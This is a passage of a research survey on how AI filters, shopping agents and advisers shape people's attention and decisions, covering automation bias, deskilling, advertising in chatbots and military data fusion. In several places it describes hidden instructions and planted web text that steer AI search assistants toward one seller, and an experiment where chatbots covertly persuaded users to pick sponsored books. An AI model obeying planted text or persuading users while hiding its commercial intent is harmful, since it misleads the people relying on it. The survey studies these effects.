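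An organisation that is unsure how well a filter's goals match its own can limit the filter's task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares handing over every decision with handing over only decisions of one kind. Handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the user learned the AI's exact beliefs and goals, she would have to agree with its preference between any two actions.

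Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of rain at 60% on every day when it will rain and at 40% on every day when it won't. His probabilities are very inaccurate, but somebody who knows nothing about the weather still does at least as well letting him decide bets about rain as deciding alone. Similarly, letting an agent sort newsletters is a much smaller commitment than letting it run an inbox. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent faces different problems from its user. An agent that can negotiate by email may get better offers than she would, or get into disputes that she would have avoided.

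The user can also restrict which proposals she will accept. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a guide to this research, reports Bengt Holmström's result that an agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to those of the person it serves. It also describes a 2018 result by Jon and Robert Kleinberg for an agent that sees all the options and proposes the one it likes best. If the user accepts only proposals above a suitable minimum value, she can get, on average, at least half of what she would get if she saw every option herself. But she has to be able to check a proposal's value, and if checking takes too much time or money to do often, the agent may misreport it.

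Designers can also withhold information from the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which facts about patients an AI may see before it predicts who needs treatment. More facts make a well-aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. In this model, the designer should reveal facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave the AI unable to tell the other patients apart.

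### Advice that replaces the reader's own checks

Even accurate advice from an AI with no goals of its own can make decisions worse, because it changes what people look up for themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who receives advice, chooses how much further information to pay for, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting the cost of that information. Advice can lower the expected quality of the decision when there are three possible situations, but never when there are only two. Attention management has the same dividing line, for a related reason. With only two situations, advice can't draw the reader's attention from one distinction to another.

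In the paper's main example, 10% of patients have a severe condition and benefit greatly from a treatment (+3). Another 30% have a mild condition and benefit a little (+1), and the treatment harms the remaining 60% (−3). Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding whether to treat. The average benefit per patient is 0.364, and the burden of testing on the doctor is equivalent to 0.244.

Now an AI flags every severe case and nobody else, so its recall and precision for severe cases are both 100%. The doctor treats the flagged patients. The treatment would harm two-thirds of the others, and testing to find the remaining third is no longer worth the cost to her, so she neither tests nor treats any of them. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. Patients with the mild condition lose because she no longer looks for them. The doctor is better off, since her result after the cost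 of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

Advice can also shift attention to the wrong cases. In one example, three of the four categories are serious and the other is routine. Advice that a case is probably routine leads the reader to spend some of her effort confirming that, and less on telling the serious categories apart. The loss in this example is only 0.6%.

Chen and colleagues also show that when some advice is harmful, making advice gradually more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. Advice that is easier to interpret can do harm too, because readers are more likely to let it replace their own checks. These theoretical results assume perfectly rational people, who do not lose skill over time or trust the AI too much, and they don't show how often such losses occur in practice. To find out, an organisation would have to record which tests, searches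 and file reviews its staff stop doing once the advice arrives. If the doctor's hospital found that she was skipping tests, it could make them cheaper for her to order, or require them for some of the patients the AI did not flag.

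## How senders and sellers adapt to automated readers

People who write emails, job applications and product descriptions can change what they send once they know or guess how a filter works, whereas a patient's scan stays the same when a program sorts it. *Strategic adaptation* means changing an item so that it does better with the filter, without making it more useful to the reader. One test is whether the sender would still make the change if the reader read everything herself.

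A tenant who changes her subject line from "quick question" to "smell of gas on the stairs" is writing more clearly, which helps both the filter and the repairs manager. A contractor who works the word "gas" into an advertisement for gutter cleaning is adapting strategically. In the simple scoring model for email, "gas" adds 4 points, which raises the advertisement's estimated chance of being important from 0.25% to 12%. If many contractors do this, the word becomes a poor sign of importance, and the designer has to reduce its weight. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, the estimated chance for the tenant's original note drops from 27% to under 2%, although she did nothing wrong.

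Some advice on writing for AI is just advice on writing well. In *The First Reader Isn't Human*, Horvath and Moore tell charities to use clear headings and to replace "we're transforming communities" with the number of people they placed in jobs. A busy grant officer would welcome both changes, but even this advice favours charities whose results are easy to count. As an example of AI screening, Horvath and Moore cite the GitLab Foundation, which received 800 applications for $4 million in grants and screened them in 30 minutes instead of hundreds of hours.

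### Cheap text and rising volume

The time it took to write a message used to limit how many each sender sent. Language models save most of that time, so people send more messages and readers install filters. Senders then write for the filters, often with the same models. They also send even more messages, because each one is less likely to succeed. If an applicant's chance at each job falls from one in 20 to one in 50, she needs 50 applications instead of 20 to expect one offer, and the extra 30 lengthen the queue for everyone else.

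In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email* (2026), John Voorhees, managing editor of the technology site MacStories, describes a "tidal wave" of AI-written pitches. LinkedIn reported 45% more job applications in 2025 than a year earlier. Cui, Dias and Ye note in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) that many people see generative AI as a main cause of the increase.

A higher volume of submissions makes more work for reviewers even when the number of good ones stays the same. Suppose a software project receives ten bug reports a week, three of them real, and each takes an hour to check. If automatically generated reports raise the total to 60 and still only three are real, the share of real reports falls from 30% to 5%, and the volunteer maintainers need 60 hours a week instead of ten to find the same three bugs. A filter would not help them for long if senders could fool it without effort.

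### How cover letters lost their value

Because a tailored job application took effort to write, it used to give employers information about the applicant beyond its contents. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs and attach a written proposal. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job.

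Workers on one site bid between $30 and $250 for jobs. Before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

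Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when employers had to choose mainly on price. Employers as a group lost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs to see what changed when the same site launched its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, since employers could not tell which proposals had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which newcomers lack, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

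They found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs. The simulation predicted a larger effect, but it removed the signal completely, whereas workers wrote only 17% of proposals with the site's tool. The simulation also predicted only 1.5% fewer hires overall, and most of the change it predicted was in who got the work.

Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* presents the economist Bo Cowgill's argument that AI can make writing either more or less informative about skill, depending on the conditions. If able people gain more from the tool than others, their letters will stand out more. On Freelancer.com, the weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the differences. But workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts got more offers, so editing may preserve some of the signal.

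A filter trained on applications sent before 2023 would have learned, correctly, that tailoring was a good sign. It would keep scoring tailored applications higher after tailoring became a weaker sign, until someone retrained it on newer results.

### Text written for the filter

Some senders write text to influence the filter. *Keyword stuffing* adds words that the filter probably looks for, such as skills copied from a job advertisement. A *hidden instruction* is text that a person will not notice, such as white text on a white page, but that a language model reads and may follow. *Generative engine optimisation* means writing pages so that AI search tools are more likely to cite or recommend them. Its methods range from clear headings to deception.

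*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites research in which specially written web page text led commercial AI search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller had a reason to use such text whatever the others did, but as more of them used it, the assistants recommended all of the products less often, leaving the sellers worse off as a group.

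Buecheler and colleagues measured how much a single sentence is worth. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. The main dataset has 113,472 trials with seven models. In six of the conditions, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The sentences looked equally strong by that measure, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

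A claim that 10,000 customers bought a product is useful if true, so a model that gives it weight is not necessarily making a mistake, although it had no way to check the claim. Rewording raises a different problem. The phrase "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" earned one of the largest premiums, even though it states the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

### What shopping agents buy

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what influences AI agents' choices. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, varying prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly assigned the products' positions and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so that they could separate the effects of positions and tags from those of the products themselves.

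All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The table shows the effect of other changes on a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

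| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents seem to discount advertising, but sellers buy advertisements mainly to get a better position. By the same estimates, when a sponsored product moves from the bottom row to the top, its chance of being chosen rises from 10% to about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, even with the "sponsored" tag. With Gemini, it rises by less than one percentage point.

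Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price. The position effects remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its position bias switched from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's share could change overnight even if the products stayed the same.

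To test how a seller might respond, the researchers also gave a second AI model one product's details and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 shopping trips. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most of the gain came from six of the 24 combinations of product and model, where market share rose by between 9 and almost 24 points. The rewrite made no significant difference in the other 18. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce only one or two significant results in 24.

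Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, and its gains came from its competitors. If all eight sellers rewrote theirs, the gains might largely cancel out, leaving everyone with the extra work. The agents also chose from a single page, for a buyer with no stated needs. Wording has less influence when the buyer is a purchasing manager with a detailed specification.

No one seems to have fully repeated this experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Buecheler and colleagues confirm that wording sways agents, but they mostly used models from the GPT-4o period. In one shopping task from *MemoryArena* (2026), which tested somewhat newer models, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked further and found one for $13.45. This is a single example, but GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to stop at the first page of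 results in *CAVEAT*. Together, these findings suggest that position still influences some newer agents.

### Who pays for the filter

The firm that runs a filter may also gain from what the filter shows. The firm can steer a reader without telling her anything false, as the broker's clean reports illustrated.

Advertising in AI assistants grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February, on its free and low-cost tiers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines those tiers. At the end of August, OpenAI said its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, which were running in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

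*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI labels the advertisements and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a separate system searches for advertisements that match the conversation, and a language model then nominates candidates. This design keeps advertisers out of the answer, but users cannot check it, and the company can change its rules. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes between March and August.

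*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much could be at stake if a provider let sponsors into the conversation. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Detection in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

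| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect in this experiment, while persuasion nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books. The labels made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that disclosure may not be an effective remedy. The harm to participants was probably small, because every group was about equally willing to give up their book for a dollar, and the sponsored books were selected at random and so were no worse than the others on average. Outside the experiment, a company that pays for promotion may have a less attractive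 product.

Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products, and a short instruction from the user removed that preference in all of them. The paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of adding the instruction.

Who deploys the agent also matters. *Jagarin* (Kadaboina, 2026) contrasts an agent that works for its user with one that works for an institution. An insurer's app will remind a customer to renew her policy, but the insurer has no reason to make it compare other companies' prices. If twenty institutions each give her an agent, each agent decides separately when to interrupt her. An agent of her own could notice that her car and home insurance expire in the same month and remind her of both at once.

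Kadaboina's own system, a prototype for Android phones, keeps the scores and the data on the user's behaviour on the phone, but sends commercial email to Google's Gemini to be read. So an agent that users install themselves can depend on a large company at an important step, and they would have to ask how that company makes money as well as who wrote the app.

### Charging for attention

If overload happens because messages are cheap to send, one remedy is to charge senders. Freelancer.com already limits bids and charges for more. Cui and colleagues report that free members got six a month, while $4.99 bought 50 and $8.95 bought 100. The $8.95 plan also included a tool that wrote proposals automatically, so the site sold a higher limit together with a tool that made it easier to reach. At about nine cents a bid, the price can't have discouraged many people.

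A refundable deposit is meant to charge only unwanted senders. The sender attaches a deposit to each message, gets it back if the recipient reads and answers, and otherwise loses it. With a $1 deposit, a sender who gets answers to nine in ten messages pays an average of ten cents per message. A spammer who gets one answer per thousand pays $999,000 to send a million messages.

Let q be the chance of an answer and V what an answer is worth to the sender. Sending pays if qV is greater than (1 − q)d, which rearranges to

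q > d / (d + V).

A deposit screens out senders who expect no answer, but it also favours those who have a lot to gain from one. With a $1 deposit, a seller who would make $500 from an answer needs only a 0.2% chance of getting one to break even, and a seller who would make $50,000 needs only a 0.002% chance.

In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues tested deposits in October 2026 with up to 16,000 simulated agents, whose decisions came from language models. One agent had to find ten of the 24 agents with a matching interest before its request expired. The researchers added enough spam that agents reading in order of arrival never reached the request. When agents read messages with deposits first, the searching agent found about 60% of the matching agents, however many agents were simulated.

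That result depends on which senders pay deposits. In a related test on a real network of email contacts, deposits worked as well as unlimited reading because only genuine requests carried them. In another test, eight of the 32 messages competing with the wanted one also carried deposits. By reading messages with deposits first, an agent that could read 16 messages found the wanted one every time, but an agent that could read only four found it less than half the time. A language model that chose from one-line previews found the message in 77% of cases, but used nearly five times as many tokens as an agent that was given the right message.

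Attackers can also outbid honest senders. A spammer who posted half the required deposit gained nothing, one who matched it returned the queue to order of arrival, and one who doubled it kept the agents from reading any genuine request. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that a deposit shows a sender's willingness to pay, not how useful the request is.

The main objection to pricing attention is that it shuts out poor senders with important news. The simulated agents did not differ in wealth, so the experiments don't measure how often this would happen. The tenant who smells gas may not have a dollar to risk on a deposit, or may not know how to pay one. She may also gain little from an answer if the leak is outside somebody else's flat. V in the formula counts only the sender's own benefit, so a deposit discourages messages whose value goes mostly to other people.

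Exemptions can reduce the problem. Suppose 40 of the repairs manager's 120 messages carry deposits and she has time to read 30. If she reads those with deposits first, she reads none of the others. Reserving ten of the 30 places for messages without deposits, chosen at random, gives the tenant's note a one in eight chance of being read. Letting tenants write without a deposit works much better, provided the system can recognise them. But this doesn't help a passer-by who smells the gas from the street and has never written to the association.

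## What filtering does to the judgement of those who decide

Whatever senders do to get past a filter, the repairs manager still reads the messages on her list and decides what to do about each one. It is tempting to conclude that her judgement is intact because a person makes the final decision. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The items she sees are enough for a good decision.
2. The filter selected them by the rule she would have used herself.
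3. If something is missing, she can ask for more, and does.

Asking for more matters most, because a reader who reliably does so can make up for a poor list or an odd selection rule.

### One manager, two shortlists

Suppose the purchasing manager needs a new supplier and 60 firms send bids. She estimates that each late delivery costs her firm $2,000. One filter passes the five cheapest bids, and another passes bids from the five firms with the fewest late deliveries. The table shows the best bid on each list and the best of all 60, based on her estimate.

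| Bid | Price | Late deliveries a year | Total cost as she reckons it | Which list includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $90,000 | 10 | $110,000 | Cheapest five |
| Birch | $104,000 | 1 | $106,000 | Most punctual five |
| Cedar | $96,000 | 3 | $102,000 | Neither |

She picks Alder from one list and Birch from the other, and would have picked Cedar if she had read everything. She applies the same standard with the same care each time, and a colleague who checked her reasoning would find no mistake. The filter can therefore determine which firm gets the contract even when her judgement is sound.

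A shortlist can be good enough without containing the best item. Choosing from the punctual list costs her $4,000 more than choosing Cedar, but she might accept that loss because reading the other 55 bids would take about 28 hours at half an hour each. However, she can't work out the loss without reading Cedar's bid, which isn't on the shortlist.

A filter that copied her rule, adding $2,000 to the price for each late delivery, would have passed Cedar. But that would not guarantee a good decision. If a late delivery really costs only $500, Alder is the best of the three at $95,000. This filter would then have repeated her mistake, while the price-only filter would have led her to a good outcome for which her judgement deserved little credit.

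An organisation can run a version of this test by giving comparable people different lists for the same cases and counting how often their decisions differ. It can't fairly test the same person twice on one case, because she will remember the first list. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) aims to teach a program when to show a decision-maker extra information. It uses similar data, in which at least two people decide each case, one with the information and one without it.

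### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether readers ask for more, under the name *automation bias*. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, define it as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking and thinking carefully. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt despite available evidence that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not point something out.

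Filters are particularly likely to cause omission errors because readers don't see what was left out. A repairs manager can check an advertisement for gutter cleaning that was wrongly marked as urgent and lose only a minute, but if the filter drops a tenant's note about the smell of gas, she has no reason to look for it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. In a simulated flying task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to respond correctly to 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

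| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six unannounced events | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall, but they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of them. On average, those with the aid thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They knew it was fallible but still did not watch the gauges closely enough.

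Whether the aid was worth having depends on how bad each kind of error was. With the aid, users handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly, but about four fewer when its instructions were wrong and a little over two fewer when it failed to announce an event. If missing an unannounced event had been more than about three times as bad as any other error, the aid would have done more harm than good.

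Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Neither type of error fell when students worked in pairs, were ordered to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias to them cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of fire, and the pilots later said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, reports that both experts and novices monitor automation less well when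 other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not cure this. Readers who install a filter because they are overloaded already have other demands on their attention.

Omissions were easier to avoid in these experiments than in an inbox, because the gauges stayed on the screen. A manager has to open another folder to find a message that her filter dropped. If an agent never fetched a page, she can't find it in anything the agent gave her. Calling this a bias on her part would be unfair, although she still misses the information.

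### Recent studies of over-reliance

Newer studies also find that people rely too much on AI, but they mostly measure commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The rates of automation bias in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. The paper notes that its design could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to correct anything before the AI gave its recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, favours a measure that also leaves out omission errors, because it counts cases in which a person gives up a correct initial answer for the AI's wrong one.

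*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. These participants could see the wrong suggestion, so people reading filtered information are probably even less inclined to search the items a filter discarded for an error they have no reason to suspect.

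Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among people who know their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. The studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

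A purchasing manager who knows her suppliers would probably resist a silly recommendation. Her knowledge protects her less against omissions. She might notice that a supplier's usual monthly figures have not arrived, but not that a foreign newspaper has reported a flood at the supplier's factory.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made while the system is in use. Loss of skill develops more slowly and makes people worse at doing the task without the system. A hospital could have either problem without the other. Its doctors might defer too readily to an AI but still do well when it is switched off, or they might use it sensibly for years and gradually lose the ability to work without it.

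The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether it was on. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

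Other things changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the second period they carried out 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as it would if those centres had been lucky in the first period. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

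Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, although the difference may be due to chance. Lost skill could explain this, but so could a change in the patients, which would lower detection both with and without AI. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called it hypothesis-generating. In an October 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss.

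A trial in Norway suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

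| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on but made no clear difference to experienced ones. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the marker without losing the ability to spot growths themselves. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for its experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

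AI may also help people acquire a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and found that training with AI improved their later performance. The study used past records and included only six doctors.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" is a better description than skill loss. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. In their view, this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool breaks down or gives misleading results. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it.

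The loss of skill could be greater with a filter than in colonoscopy. A doctor who uses AI still sees the bowel wall on the screen and can practise examining it. A manager whose filter removes three-quarters of her mail gets no practice at picking out the odd message among routine ones, and may forget what routine ones look like. The colonoscopy studies did not test this.

### Learning from what the filter shows

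A reader can also fail to learn a skill because the filter never shows her the items she would learn from. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from tests that an algorithm chooses. The true risk is a constant plus the sum of a × x over all the tests, where x is a test's result and a is the weight it deserves. The results are independent and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The doctor gives each test her own weight, h, which may be wrong.

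Her average squared error rises by a² if she doesn't see a test and by (a − h)² if she does, because she may misread it. An algorithm designed to minimise her error only for the present patient should therefore show a test if (a − h)² is smaller than a².

In the paper's example, the correct weights for the three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Hiding the most informative test adds 0.09 to her error, while showing it adds 0.25 because she gives it far too much weight. Her error for this patient is smallest if the algorithm hides that test and shows the other two.

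Now suppose she learns the right weight for a test after using it once.

| Tests shown | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two she understands best | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

Showing the doctor all three tests is worse for the first patient, but the total outcome is better from the third patient onwards. If the algorithm always hides the best test, the doctor never learns how to read it. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests when its designer gives more weight to future cases or when the doctor learns faster.

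This complicates the idea that a filter should select as its reader would. A filter that suits her present understanding may give the best results in the short term but preserve her mistakes for years. Noti and colleagues suggest weather apps as an everyday example. Many apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

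The model assumes that a doctor who sees a test often enough will eventually weigh it correctly, but for that she needs to find out what happened to her patients. The algorithm also requires information about what she believes and how quickly she learns, which few designers have about their users. Even so, a designer could apply the basic idea by letting through a few items that a reader tends to misjudge, along with their eventual outcomes, when a mistake would do little damage.

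### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses differences in standard deviations because the experiments used different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

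Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They cite a set of experiments that kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

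Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

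The main pattern has therefore held despite the change in technology. The newer analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The newer finding is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

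*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model barely improved diagnosis, even though the model was better at it than the doctors. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76% on written cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

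When a filter selects information and a person decides what to do with it, having the person decide last does not ensure a better decision. Readers who are better than the filter at spotting what matters can use that skill only on the items it passes, and those who are worse at it may do harm by overruling the filter's ranking.

### Interpretation before the human decision

If selecting information can settle an outcome, it matters most when people could be killed. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some AI agents would make human control over military strikes meaningless, even if an officer approved every strike. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is writing about agents that perform data fusion, combining drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture.

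Older fusion systems follow goals and rules set in advance. An agent built on a language model can decide which sensor to consult next and when to ask a person. It also interprets vague reports, breaks a commander's order into smaller goals, and draws on its memory of earlier events. Suppose a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number of trucks. The agent might decide that the mismatch is significant. The officer then receives a threat assessment in which the agent has already decided what the reports mean.

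International proposals for governing such weapons call for human judgement. People disagree about what that requires, but Davidovic argues that, at the very least, a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation of what happened. Why a force struck one target and not another depends mainly on the aims of the mission and on the data that identified the target. Agents of this kind would process both, so Davidovic concludes that the officer's approval would explain too little to count as the judgement the proposals ask for.

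She compares the officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that somebody resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the police officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers two other defences. The first is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps revising its goals and drawing on new memories may end up too far from what its developers or commanders intended. The second is that people can monitor the agent as it works. She thinks only another AI could keep up, and that AI would have to do some interpreting itself. She regards a ban as unrealistic, and recommends better testing, some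 fixed rules that no language model interprets, and less reliance on human approval as the main safeguard.

The paper is a philosophical argument about likely uses. Davidovic takes Lattice, a system made by the defence company Anduril, as her model, but says there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its core.

The example of the manager with two shortlists supports her central point, because it shows that a person can reason perfectly and still not determine the result. But it also suggests that control is a matter of degree. If both lists had contained Cedar, the manager would have chosen it each time, and her judgement would have explained much of the result. Similarly, a police officer who passes the alibi on leaves the prosecutor with a real decision.

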